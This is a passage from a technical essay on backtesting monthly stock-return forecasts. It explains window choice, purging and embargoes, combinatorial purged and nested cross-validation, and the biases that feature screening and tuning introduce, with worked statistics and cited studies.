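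Campbell and Thompson gave a monthly R² of 0.43% for a smoothed earnings yield. A feature with that true R² has a correlation of 0.066 with returns, using one-month labels for simplicity. Estimation error lowers its expected R² by 0.56 percentage points with the rolling window's 177 rows and by 0.24 with the expanding window's 417, a difference of about a third of a point. The rolling window's expected R² is therefore negative, even though the feature does predict returns. The rolling window matches the expanding window only if the correlation in the middle of the expanding window, around 2007, differed from today's by at least 0.057, which means the feature was either almost useless then or nearly twice as strong as it is now.

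That calculation makes the expanding window the better default for weak monthly signals. In Schnaubelt's simulations with drifting data, rolling windows did about as well as expanding ones with linear models but worse with random forests, which average many decision trees and gain more from extra data. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of sentiment and volatility in 11 stocks, bases its main conclusions on expanding windows and reports a 252-day rolling window as a separately labelled check. Fixing these roles in advance matters because an analyst who runs both and reports the better one has used the test data to choose her window.

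### Test blocks and refitting

Each fitted model is usually used for the length of one test block. Castro Marín (2021) notes in a master's thesis, *Walk-Forward Optimization Algorithm for Time-Series Models*, that researchers generally choose this length arbitrarily. Yearly blocks require 21 runs of the whole pipeline, including feature selection, while monthly refitting would require about 250.

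Waiting a year to refit makes little difference here. When the analyst makes her forecast at the end of November 2005, her model lacks 11 of the 188 usable rows because they became usable after she fitted it. In the last year of the test it lacks at most 11 of about 430. The feature values still update every month, and only the choice of features and their coefficients stay fixed. Waiting longer can matter. *Information Flow and Market Risk* splits its test period into five blocks of roughly 1,034 trading days and refits once before each, so in the rolling version a model fitted on one year of data makes forecasts for the next four. The paper states this, but a reader who saw only the phrase "rolling window" might assume daily refitting.

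The outer test should refit the model on the schedule the analyst would follow with real money. If she would review the model every December, the test should refit it then. An intraday strategy may need weekly refitting because market conditions can change too quickly for a yearly schedule.

She should pool the monthly returns of all 21 blocks before computing a Sharpe ratio, because the standard error of a one-year Sharpe ratio is about 1.0. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 loses money in about 31% of years, or six or seven of the 21. For the same reason, rules that count good blocks are weak filters. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) lets a strategy proceed to the final test data only if it passes in a majority of walk-forward windows and has no catastrophic failure in any. If passing meant only making a profit, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of zero would have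 a 50% chance of passing in at least 11 of 21 years.

### The gap that the horizon requires

Li states the rule for training rows in terms of when their labels become known. A row with origin $s$ and horizon $H$ is usable at time $t$ only if

$$s + H \le t$$

With a three-month horizon, the latest usable row at the end of December 2004 is September 2004, whose label covers October through December. The October row's label runs through January 2005 and the November row's through February, so the analyst cannot compute either on 31 December. A program working on a finished spreadsheet can compute both because the later returns are already in the file.

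If she leaves the two rows in, the model trains on returns from January and February 2005, which are also part of the first test label. Purging removes both rows. In general, the number of rows to purge is the label horizon, measured in rows, minus one. One-month labels on monthly data therefore need no purging, and a 20-day label on daily data needs 19 rows removed. The expanding design then looks like this.

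| Block | Forecast origins | Training rows | Number | Purged rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dec 2004 to Nov 2005 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2004 | 177 | Oct, Nov 2004 |
| 2 | Dec 2005 to Nov 2006 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2005 | 189 | Oct, Nov 2005 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 21 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2024 | 417 | Oct, Nov 2024 |

The last block has only ten origins because the labels for October and November 2025 extend into 2026. The October and November 2004 rows return to the training data for the second block, when their labels are a year old. As *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* explains, purging is specific to each pair of training window and test block, so a row excluded from one pair can be safe to use in the next.

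Some designs leave a slightly larger gap. *Information Flow and Market Risk* drops one row for each day of the horizon, which is one more than the minimum if a label starts on the day after its origin. Dropping the extra row loses almost no data and guards against mistakes about whether a label ends before or after the forecast.

### When an embargo matters

An embargo drops more training rows just after a test block. The walk-forward test has no training rows there, so it needs no embargo. López de Prado, who popularised both methods in finance, also argues that no embargo is needed, because a training label that ends before the test begins contains only information available at the time of the forecast.

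Unlike walk-forward designs, K-fold designs train on both sides of the test block, so they need purging on both sides. Suppose the analyst holds out the 12 origins from December 2009 to November 2010 and trains on everything else. She has to purge October and November 2009. She also has to purge December 2010 and January 2011, because their labels overlap the last test label, which covers December 2010 to February 2011.

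The February 2011 row's label does not overlap any test label, but its features may still include data from the test period. A 12-month return, for example, would cover March 2010 to February 2011, all of which fall within test labels. López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the rows, which he says is often enough. For 432 rows, that is four months, February to May 2011. The 12-month return in the June 2011 row would still include eight months from the test period. To exclude all test-period returns, the analyst would have to extend the embargo through January 2012, so she should base its length on the longest look-back among her features rather than on a percentage of the rows.

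### What 21 years of returns can detect

López de Prado gives a formula for the probability that a true Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen value, which he takes from earlier work with David Bailey. It implies that the standard error of a monthly Sharpe ratio is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \gamma_3\,SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\,SR^2}{T-1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of months, $\gamma_3$ measures the skewness of returns (negative when large losses are more common than large gains) and $\gamma_4$ measures the fatness of the tails, with 3 for a normal distribution. Monthly Sharpe ratios are so small that the numerator is close to 1. With 252 monthly returns from 2005 to 2025, the standard error is about 0.063 a month, or 0.22 a year, which is one divided by the square root of 21. Moderately negative skewness and fat tails raise it by about 5%.

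Over a 21-year test, a measured Sharpe ratio must reach about 0.43 to differ from zero at the 5% level. A strategy needs a true Sharpe ratio of about 0.61 to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. Holding US stocks, with their long-run ratio of 0.374, would pass in only about 40% of 21-year periods.

Comparing two strategies is harder, unless their returns move together. If their monthly returns are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 0.31, and the difference must reach 0.60 to be significant. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two versions of the same pipeline, the standard error falls to about 0.10 and a difference of 0.19 is enough. The test can therefore detect the effect of a small change to the pipeline more easily than it can establish that either version makes money.

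Out-of-sample R² has the same weakness. When the true R² is small, its standard error is about $2\sqrt{R^2/T}$. For a true value of 0.43% and 252 one-month forecasts, that is 0.8 percentage points, about twice the true value. Switching to three-month labels does not add information, although it still leaves 250 scored forecasts. Li shows that overlapping labels of independent returns have a correlation of two-thirds one month apart and one-third two months apart. If the forecast errors follow the same pattern, the 250 forecasts contain about as much information as 83 independent ones.

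Selecting features on the full sample can be enough to reach the Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.43. With one-month labels, if the best of 100 noise features is chosen using all 432 months, its Sharpe ratio in this test would average about 0.45.

### Ordinary k-fold for autoregressions

The walk-forward test never scores the first 15 years and trains its early models on relatively few rows, whereas k-fold cross-validation scores every row and trains on most of the sample each time. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* reports no consensus on the right method for time series, but walk-forward testing is so common in finance that, according to *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, people use "backtest" as a synonym for it.

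Li's inequality also gives the price of k-fold. If $\Lambda$ is the largest share of the sample that any fold uses as training data from the future of a test row, then

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda$$

Five-fold cross-validation with unshuffled blocks has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 1$ and $\Lambda = 0.8$. Here $\Lambda$ is the share of the data that comes after the first block and is used to train the model tested on that block. Whether this does harm depends on what information the later data contain about the test rows.

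Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for an autoregression if the model's errors are uncorrelated. An autoregression forecasts a series from its own past values, so a random split puts test labels among the training features. But when the errors are uncorrelated, the past values account for all the dependence between rows, and nothing in the training rows helps to predict the error in a test row. Hyndman had stated the conclusion more broadly in R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), writing that the method works for any model whose predictors are lagged values of the response.

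The analyst's problem does not meet these conditions. Her three-month labels overlap, so her errors are correlated even if monthly returns are independent. Her features include inflation and valuation ratios as well as past returns. Schnaubelt adds that the theory assumes a stationary process (one whose behaviour does not change over time), which is hard to defend for 36 years of market history.

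Li's experiment on pure noise shows how much overlapping labels can inflate a cross-validation score. Li generated 3,000 independent random returns, labelled each row with the sum of the next 20, and used four moving averages of past returns as features. The model found the most similar training row and copied its label. The correlation between forecast and outcome should have been zero, but shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave 0.32, because nearly every test row had a neighbour in the training data with almost the same features and label. Unshuffled five-fold gave 0.004, since only the rows near the edges of each block had such neighbours.

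When Li also removed the training rows near each test row, the false correlation fell from 0.34 with no removal to 0.13 with two rows removed on each side and 0.01 with ten. Such leaks cause unusually high inflation in a model that copies its nearest neighbour, so a regression on a few features would show less.

### Input sequences built before the split

A similar problem arises with models that take a window of recent values as input. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) reports tests of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, on 1,462 daily temperature records. In the leaky version, the researchers built all the input sequences and then split them into training and test sets. In the clean version, they split the records first and built the sequences separately in each part. They measured how much lower the leaky version's error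 was across five combinations of window length and forecast distance.

| Validation scheme | Reduction in measured error from leakage |
|---|---|
| Two-way split (80% training, 20% test) | −2.5% to 2.6% |
| Three-way split (70%, 10%, 20%) | 1.6% to 5.0% |
| 10-fold, unshuffled | 3.7% to 20.5% |

The two largest reductions under 10-fold validation, 19.3% and 20.5%, came when the model forecast two and three steps ahead. This fits the argument for an embargo. In 10-fold validation, training sequences that start just after a test block contain the test values as inputs. In a chronological split, a test sequence that reaches back into the training period uses only past values, which a forecaster would have.

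The size of the effect is less certain. The clean 10-fold error at two steps had a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47 across repeated runs, and the clean version also had shorter stretches from which to build its sequences. The percentages probably do not carry over to markets, because monthly returns do not change slowly from one row to the next as daily temperatures do.

### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

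López de Prado accepts that a walk-forward test is easy to interpret and free of leakage if purged properly. His main objection is that it tests a single path through history, which a researcher can easily overfit by repeated tries. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) likewise calls holding out one test set unreliable for investment backtests. His alternative, combinatorial purged cross-validation, tests many combinations of blocks. It divides the rows into $N$ groups in time order, holds out every possible set of $k$ groups in turn, and trains on the rest after purging and an embargo. The number of complete test paths is

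$$\frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

With six groups and two held out, there are 15 splits, and each group is tested in five of them. Every month has five forecasts, each from a different model. The researcher joins one set of forecasts for each group into a path covering the whole history, does this five times, and obtains five Sharpe ratios instead of one. The analyst's groups would each span six years, and each model would train on up to 288 rows. *skfolio* (2025), a Python portfolio library, includes both this method and a walk-forward splitter.

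The five paths show how much the result depends on which years trained the model. All five trade through the same 432 months, so a lucky decade for the index affects every path. The spread of their Sharpe ratios can therefore be far narrower than the true uncertainty, which is still a standard error of about 0.17 for 36 years of returns.

Adding paths can also leave the models too little training data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (Nicolini, Gopalan and colleagues, 2024) used ten groups and held out eight, which gave 45 splits and 36 paths, with 21 trading days for both purge and embargo. The training sets averaged only about 3.5 years. The paper compared methods across the paths with Tukey's test, which checks for differences between group averages and treats observations as independent. Since the 36 paths reuse the same returns, the test is likely to find differences too readily.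 With the same settings, the analyst would train on about 86 monthly rows.

Karpman, Basu and Easley (2022), in *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, used a simpler version. They divided their sample into equal intervals, tested on each in turn and removed five days of data on either side of it, with forecasts that looked slightly more than four trading days ahead. They acknowledge that this sometimes tests a model on data from before its training period, which no trader could do, and for some analyses they used a chronological split instead. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) mentions a 2024 comparison in which the combinatorial method limited overfitting better, but describes walk-forward testing as the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

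### Drift and training on the future

Purging and embargoes remove training rows close to the test block, but the remaining rows can still come from after a change in how the market works. If the link between valuations and returns changed after the 2008 crisis, a model trained on 2012 to 2025 has already learned the new link when it forecasts 2010. Li argues that no embargo can fix this. Testing a model on years before its training data can show that this type of model fits the period, but not that anyone could have earned the return at the time.

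López de Prado disputes that training on future data inflates a model's test results. He argues that if it did, tests run backwards through history would systematically beat tests run forwards. He says they do not, but gives no figures. Schnaubelt's comparison of eight validation schemes reports figures that show a bias.

Schnaubelt simulated series with known kinds of drift, held back the last 20% of each, and compared how closely different validation schemes could estimate the error on that part from the first 80%. Over 1,000 repetitions, k-fold came closest when there was no drift. When the autoregressive coefficients declined by 10% over 10,000 observations, random k-fold overestimated a linear model's R² by 3.2 percentage points, k-fold with unshuffled blocks by 3.0, and an expanding walk-forward test by 1.8. All the schemes overestimated R² because the series became less predictable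 over time.

The ranking of the schemes depended on the strength and type of drift. When the decline was below about 6%, most schemes did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, forward tests did best, and beyond that a single test on the most recent 10% of the data was most accurate. When the coefficients moved up and down in cycles, k-fold was better again because the future resembled the past.

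Schnaubelt then repeated the comparison on real data, using daily returns of S&P 500 members from 1990 to 2015. Each of the 1,000 repetitions drew about five years of data and 250 stocks. The models used past returns to forecast whether a stock would beat the median stock. The table shows by how many percentage points each scheme overstated accuracy on the held-back period.

| Scheme | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
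|---|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Unshuffled k-fold | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Expanding walk-forward | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Rolling walk-forward | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The scheme with the lowest average squared error was a variant that tested each model on all later data instead of only the next block. For random forests, its typical error was 0.51 percentage points smaller than that of random k-fold. These amounts are large for models that are typically right about 54% of the time. An overstatement of 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their four-point edge over a coin flip. The forward tests also overstated accuracy, by around 0.2 points, so keeping the time order reduces the bias from drift but doesn't remove it.

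The evidence is less favourable to forward testing in small samples. When Schnaubelt shortened the simulated series to fewer than about 2,000 observations, unshuffled k-fold gave the most accurate estimates, because the forward tests trained on too few rows. The analyst has 432 observations. However, the simulated series were far more predictable than stock returns, and Schnaubelt tested fixed models without searching for features.

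She also needs to know whether following her pipeline since 2004 would have made money, and only the forward test simulates that. She can still use purged k-fold for a second estimate, reported separately. Li also allows it in the inner loop, where all the rows it moves between training and validation come before the outer test block.

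## Choosing features and settings inside each training window

The 21 outer blocks determine which rows each model may train on, but the analyst must still choose features and settings. Suppose she ranks 100 candidate features by t-statistic, keeps the top 5, 10, 20 or 40, and fits a ridge regression with one of five shrinkage penalties. She then has 20 configurations and must pick one before each block. If she picks by comparing outer scores, the outer blocks become validation data. She needs a second set of scores, computed only from rows she could have trained on at the time.

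### The nested algorithm

For each outer block, her program goes through these steps:

1. Take the outer training window, meaning every row whose label period has ended by the block's first forecast origin.
2. Cut this window into five inner splits, each with an inner training part and an inner validation part, and purge the rows between them whose labels overlap.
3. In each split, fit the data preparation (such as the medians that fill gaps) on the inner training part and apply it to the validation part.
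4. On the same inner training part, compute the 100 t-statistics and rank the features.
5. For each of the 20 configurations, keep the top features, fit the ridge regression and record its squared errors on the validation part.
6. Add up each configuration's squared errors over the five splits and pick the lowest total.
7. Using that configuration, repeat the preparation, ranking and fitting on the whole outer window.
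8. Forecast the outer block once and store the forecasts.

After the last block, she pools the 250 stored forecasts and computes one out-of-sample R² and one Sharpe ratio. For the first outer block, whose window runs from January 1990 to September 2004, the inner splits could look like this:

| Inner split | Validation origins | Inner training rows | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dec 1999 to Nov 2000 | Jan 1990 to Sep 1999 | 117 |
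| 2 | Dec 2000 to Nov 2001 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2000 | 129 |
| 3 | Dec 2001 to Nov 2002 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2001 | 141 |
| 4 | Dec 2002 to Nov 2003 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2002 | 153 |
| 5 | Dec 2003 to Sep 2004 | Jan 1990 to Sep 2003 | 165 |

The inner loop chooses only how many features to keep and how much to shrink their coefficients. It produces five feature lists, which the program discards. The list used to forecast 2005 comes from step 7 and may differ from all five.

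According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone was the first to clearly distinguish cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing one. In a nested design, the inner loop chooses the model and the outer loop assesses it. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, applied the same separation to equity-index futures, fixing the protocol in advance and barring the use of test data for selection. This separation keeps model selection from inflating the score, but it doesn't guarantee good performance. In a falling market, Wright's preferred method had a Sharpe ratio of -2.29, against -3.62 for the baseline.

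### Ranking the features too early

A common mistake is to tune the penalty inside each training window but rank the features on the full sample. For example, an analyst computes t-statistics on all 432 rows, keeps the ten best features, and then runs a correct nested search over the penalty. She can truthfully report that she used nested cross-validation, but the returns in every outer block have already helped choose the features, and the nested search cannot remove that bias. With one-month labels, an equally weighted sum of the ten best features would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 in the test years even if all 100 features were noise.

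Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, list estimating pipeline steps on the full data set as a separate error from tuning outside the loop. Sauer and colleagues call it "incomplete resampling". They suspect that people sometimes take it for a harmless shortcut, because software that cannot train the whole pipeline with one command leaves them to repeat every step by hand in every fold. They make an exception for steps that estimate nothing from the data, such as taking logarithms, which can run on the full data set if they come before the first step that does estimate something.

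A milder version of the mistake is to rank the features on the whole outer window and only then make the inner splits. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes a Python framework that works in this order. The outer block stays untouched, so the reported score is not inflated, but the inner scores are, because the validation rows helped to choose the features. In the first outer window, the best of 100 noise features has a correlation of about 0.21 with returns over the 177 rows, and its correlation in the inner validation rows averages the same. The inner search therefore tends to pick a light penalty, which makes the model worse. With almost no shrinkage, that feature's forecasts for the outer block would have an R² of about -4%.

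### Inner validation schemes

The simplest inner scheme is a single validation period. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compared forecasting methods on US stocks in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, using a validation period between the training data and the test year that moved forward each year. With this scheme, the analyst would fit each configuration for her first outer block once, on the 117 rows up to September 1999, and score it on the origins from December 1999 to September 2004. The inner walk-forward in the table above scores the same origins but updates the model every year. Purged k-fold scores every row in the window and trains on rows from both sides of each validation block.

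| Inner scheme | Validation rows, first outer block | Rows in each inner fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single period | 58 | 117 | The model is up to five years out of date when scored |
| Walk-forward, five splits | 58 | 117 to 165 | Early fits use few rows |
| Purged five-fold | 177 | about 140 | Training on later rows hides drift |

Purged k-fold doesn't leak data from the outer block into the inner loop, because all of its rows come before that block. But the analyst may pick a configuration that would have worked in the past only with knowledge of later data, and any harm from this shows up in the outer score.

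None of the schemes has enough data to choose reliably between similar configurations. Suppose, with one-month labels, that two configurations both have a true R² of 0.43% and that their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference between their measured R² values is about 0.8 percentage points over 58 rows and 0.4 over 177. The first figure is nearly twice the true R², so the inner loop can't reliably tell whether ten features work better than twenty.

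Validation on 58 rows can still rule out very poor configurations. A model with forty features and almost no penalty, fitted on 177 rows, loses more than 20 percentage points of R² to estimation error, which is obvious even in a sample that small. I would expect much the same from any short monthly record. For such cases, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* sensibly recommends picking the simplest configuration whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

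### What the search costs

Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits in a nested design as

$$K_o\,(K_i\,|\Lambda| + 1)$$

where $K_o$ is the number of outer blocks, $K_i$ the number of inner splits and $|\Lambda|$ the number of configurations. The extra 1 is the refit in step 7. The analyst needs 21 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 2,121 fits. A laptop can run that many ridge regressions on a few hundred rows in seconds, but a neural network that takes ten minutes to train would need about 15 days. Running the 20 configurations straight through the outer blocks, with no inner loop, would take 420 fits.

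She can cut the count in several ways:

| Change | Fits | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Try 10 random configurations instead of 20 | 1,071 | The search may miss a good one |
| Use two inner splits | 861 | Noisier choice |
| Tune every third year, refit every year | 721 | Settings go up to three years without review |
| Use a single validation period | 441 | One stretch of market decides |
| Tune once, on the first window | 121 | Everything rests on 177 rows ending in 2004 |

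Sauer and colleagues used two inner folds and ten outer folds, reasoning that the inner loop only has to find a good enough configuration, not measure its error precisely. None of these cuts in computation causes leakage, but they change the procedure that the outer loop tests, so the analyst has to use the same procedure with real money.

Two other shortcuts reduce the computation without changing the results. First, one ranking per inner split serves all 20 configurations, so she needs only 126 rankings in total, including those in step 7. Second, with expanding windows and an inner walk-forward on the same yearly calendar, most of the fits are duplicates. For example, the model that forecasts 2005 in the first outer block trains on the same 177 rows as the model that validates on 2005 for the second. She can therefore run all 20 configurations once through the 25 yearly blocks that start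 between December 1999 and December 2023, which takes 500 fits, and look up the results. The last outer block needs one more fit, for a total of 501. The nested test then amounts to switching each December to the configuration that forecast best over the past five years.

### Why the winning score is too good

Even when every step runs on the right rows, the configuration that wins the inner search scores well partly by luck. Varma and Simon measured this on simulated gene data with no signal. Each data set had 40 samples, split evenly between two classes, and 6,000 random features. They tuned a shrunken centroids classifier, which assigns a sample to the nearest class average after pulling the averages together by an adjustable amount, and recorded the ten-fold cross-validation error of the best setting. Over at least 1,000 data sets, this error averaged 37.8%, although the true error was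 50%. It was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets.

They also tuned a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They reselected three features by t-statistic in every fold, so none of the bias came from screening. Tuning two settings alone brought the average error down to 41.7%.

Nesting removed the optimistic bias. For shrunken centroids, the nested error averaged 54.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Varma and Simon attribute the excess error to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be right, because the data had no signal and an extra training sample would not help. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample puts its class in the minority among the other 39, so the classifier tends to predict the other class.

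Their explanation of the bias is short. Suppose $k$ settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to land above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one is below the true error is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

which is practically certain for 20 settings. That gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For $m$ configurations that are equally good, the best score exceeds the true one by about

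$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E_m$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of each score, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors and $E_m$ is the average largest value among $m$ independent standard normal variables, or 1.87 for 20.

Suppose the analyst skips the inner loop, runs all 20 configurations through the 21 outer blocks and reports the best. Each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.22. The reported Sharpe ratio is about 0.13 too high if the correlation between configurations is 0.9, and about 0.29 too high if it is 0.5. If each configuration has a true R² of 0.43%, the reported R² is about half a percentage point too high at a correlation of 0.9. Tuning bias is much smaller than the Sharpe ratio of 1.0 that early screening produces from noise, but it is as large as a real monthly signal.

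### KellyBoost and its two scores

*KellyBoost* (Li, 2026) keeps the score that ranks configurations strictly separate from the score that measures performance. The model is a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, and it outputs portfolio weights for eight assets, including stocks, Treasuries, gold and cash. It is trained to maximise the average log growth of wealth over 20 trading days.

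Li chose the settings and features on data from February 2003 to December 2012. To rank the 7,871 candidate features, Li fitted a small model once for nearly every one and put the top 300 in a pool. A random local search then ran for an hour on 30 processor cores, changing settings and adding or dropping features. The program scored each configuration by testing it on single days spaced 11 rows apart. For each test day, it purged the 19 rows before, removed 60 rows after, and trained on everything else in the segment, including later years. Li then kept the best configuration's settings and features fixed and ran a walk-forward test from January 2013 to July 2026, refitting the model at each of 163 monthly decisions.

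The winner's selection score was 4.19% log growth per 20 days, which would compound to about 70% a year. Its walk-forward score was 0.47%, or 6.2% a year. Li never presents the selection score as performance and calls it "near-in-sample by construction", since the models behind it had trained on data from after their test days.

The gap has several causes that the study can't separate. Some of it is tuning bias, and some comes from training on later data. Four of the five selected features summarise two years of prices, so excluding the 60 rows after each test day from training still leaves training rows whose features cover the test period. Market conditions also differed during 2013–2026.

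Li's results show little sign that the inflated selection scores still put configurations in the right order. Of the four versions of the model compared, the two with middling selection scores, 3.50 and 1.43, scored 0.65 and 0.67 in the walk-forward test, and both beat the version with the highest selection score. The feature search roughly doubled every method's selection score, but in the walk-forward test it raised one rival method from 0.38 to 0.82 and made both neural networks worse; one fell from 0.49 to 0.20. With only 163 decisions, Li could not separate any two of the main methods statistically, so these reversals may be chance. But a selection score that rises from 1.43 to 4.19 with no visible gain in the walk-forward test is a poor guide to choosing a configuration.

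### What the nested score measures

Li selected once, at the end of 2012, so the walk-forward result measures that single choice. The analyst selects 21 times and may use a different model or feature list in each block, so her pooled score measures the selection procedure rather than any one model or feature list.

Older papers on gene data make the same point. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, cross-validation estimates the error of the algorithm for building models, and the model to use in future is the one built on all the samples. *Estimating misclassification error* warns against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a particular trained classifier.

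So at the end of December 2025, the analyst should run steps 1 to 7 again on all 429 usable rows and use the resulting model for 2026. She should not deploy the model from whichever block scored best. She also should not rerun the test with only the features that appeared most often in the 21 lists, such as inflation, which appeared in 18. The early blocks would then use features chosen with returns up to 2025, which is full-sample selection again.

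The nested score also accounts only for the choices that the program repeats in each training window. Sauer and colleagues point out that manual tuning usually can't be nested, because people can't repeat an informal search 21 times and may not remember what they tried. In their experiment, which predicted the daily cost of palliative care with decision trees, the manual tuner tried 16 combinations of data preparation and kept the one that fitted the training data best. With 362 training rows, the reported R² was typically 0.25 higher than the R² on new data. The gap was 0.18 for an untuned model scored on its own training data. No version had a typical R² above 0.074 on new data.

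### Feature lists that change from year to year

The 21 lists will differ, but lists that change little from one year to the next are only weak evidence of a real signal, because expanding windows reuse earlier months along with any chance correlations in them. Suppose that all 100 features are noise and the analyst keeps ten, again with one-month labels. The first two outer windows share 177 rows, out of 189 in the larger one, so on average about eight of the ten features are the same in both. Even the first and last windows have three or four features in common.

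Changes in the selected features from window to window are also weak evidence against a signal. A feature with a true R² of 0.43% has only about a 23% chance of making the top ten in the first window and about a 38% chance in the last. Correlated features, such as the dividend-price and earnings-price ratios, add to the turnover because a few extra months of data can cause one to replace the other with almost no effect on the forecast.

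*Sequential Structure in Intraday Futures Data* (Mesfin, 2026) describes a failed attempt to forecast the daily direction of Nasdaq-100 futures. The study used boosted trees on 29 features, in three expanding walk-forward steps that tested on 2023, 2024 and 2025. The model was right on 50.00% of test days, while the market closed up, by the study's definition, on about 53% of days in the sample. No feature dominated in all three steps. In a second model, built on the first hour of trading, the most important feature was a volatility ratio in the first step, the return of the sixth five-minute bar in the second and the return of the tenth bar in the third.

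Mesfin takes the changing ranks as confirmation that the models fitted noise, but the models' accuracy is better evidence of that. Mesfin fixed the settings in advance and selected no features, so the study shows that importance rankings were unstable over only three steps, not that feature selection was unstable. The return of the second five-minute bar stayed among the second model's top five features throughout, yet that model was right only 50.45% of the time.

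### Stability selection

An analyst who wants a steadier list can build steadiness into the selection rule. Stability selection, which Barnard credits to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, repeats the selection on many random resamples of the training rows and counts how often each feature gets in. With $B$ resamples, and $\hat S^{(b)}$ for the features selected in resample $b$, the frequency for feature $k$ is

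$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left[k \in \hat S^{(b)}\right]$$

In each resample, Barnard's framework selects the features whose importance is above the median. It then keeps those selected in at least 70% of resamples.

This method protects against a feature list that depends on a few rows, but not against a feature that looks useful by chance over the whole window, since every resample draws on the same months. If importance is the size of the t-statistic, a rough calculation suggests that about 14 of 100 pure-noise features would pass Barnard's threshold. Barnard says the method aims at reproducible lists and sometimes slightly reduces accuracy compared with keeping every feature.

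In the nested algorithm, the resampling belongs in step 4, within each inner training part, and again in step 7. With 100 resamples, the 126 rankings become 12,600, which are still quick to compute with t-statistics. Because the analyst's three-month labels overlap, she should resample blocks of consecutive months instead of single rows.

### Whether nesting is necessary

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that most people don't need nested cross-validation. They compared two ways of choosing among 12 classification algorithms on 115 data sets. The flat way tunes each algorithm by five-fold cross-validation and picks the one with the best tuned score. The nested way adds an outer loop to score the tuned algorithms. Wainer and Cawley then checked both picks on the half of the data they had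 set aside.

Cross-validation with and without nesting led to the same choice of algorithm 62% of the time, and 71% when the choice was among the three strongest. The average gap in accuracy between the two choices was smaller than the error of a nested estimate. Nesting also doesn't change the final settings, because the practitioner tunes on all the data at the end either way.

Wainer and Cawley make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They agree that the flat score is too high, but argue that it is too high by a similar amount for every algorithm, so the best one still tends to score highest. They exclude researchers who want to show that one algorithm beats another. In their results, boosted trees, which had one more setting to tune than their main rivals, ranked first under flat scoring but third under nested scoring. According to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for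 QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, selection bias may also be negligible when the choice is between a few stable models. Baygin and colleagues see little benefit in nesting for a model with no data-driven choices and a large untouched test set.

All of the algorithms that Wainer and Cawley tested had between one and three settings, but they also describe an experiment by Cawley and Talbot (2010) that compared a classifier with a single width setting to one with a separate width for every input. The classifier with more settings looked better under flat scoring. Under nested scoring, the simpler classifier was significantly better on seven of 13 data sets, and the more complex classifier on only one.

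Choosing features is closer to the classifier with a setting for every input. Keeping ten features out of 100 means picking one of about 17 trillion possible lists. Feature screening also breaks the condition the argument depends on, because it does not inflate all candidates' scores equally. It raises the score of a pipeline that keeps 50 lucky features far more than the score of a pipeline that keeps one, so a flat comparison would favour the longer list. It would also usually rank ten noise features, with an apparent Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 over the analyst's 432 months, above a single genuine predictor with a true ratio of 0.4, getting the choice wrong as well as the score.

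A compromise is to rank the features inside each outer training window but choose among the 20 configurations by their outer scores. This removes the screening bias but leaves the tuning bias of about 0.13 in Sharpe ratio, or half a percentage point of R², which is too much for monthly return forecasts. It also saves little computation, since this flat version takes 420 fits and the nested walk-forward takes 501 if the program reuses duplicate fits.

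## Data preparation that uses later observations

The nested algorithm fits each preparation step on training rows. This prevents leakage when the step only estimates a constant, such as a median, but not when it computes a row's value from later rows. If the June 2008 row of the analyst's spreadsheet contains a smoothed price that uses July's price, the leak exists before the program makes its first split. Purging a few training rows would still leave the leak in every test row.

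### Scaling, missing values and principal components

To scale a feature, the analyst subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation. The correct form takes both numbers from the training window and applies the same two numbers to the test rows:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

Calculating scaling constants from the full sample often changes forecasts very little. An ordinary regression with an intercept makes the same forecasts whichever constants are used, because its coefficients adjust, and a decision tree depends only on the order of the values, which scaling preserves.

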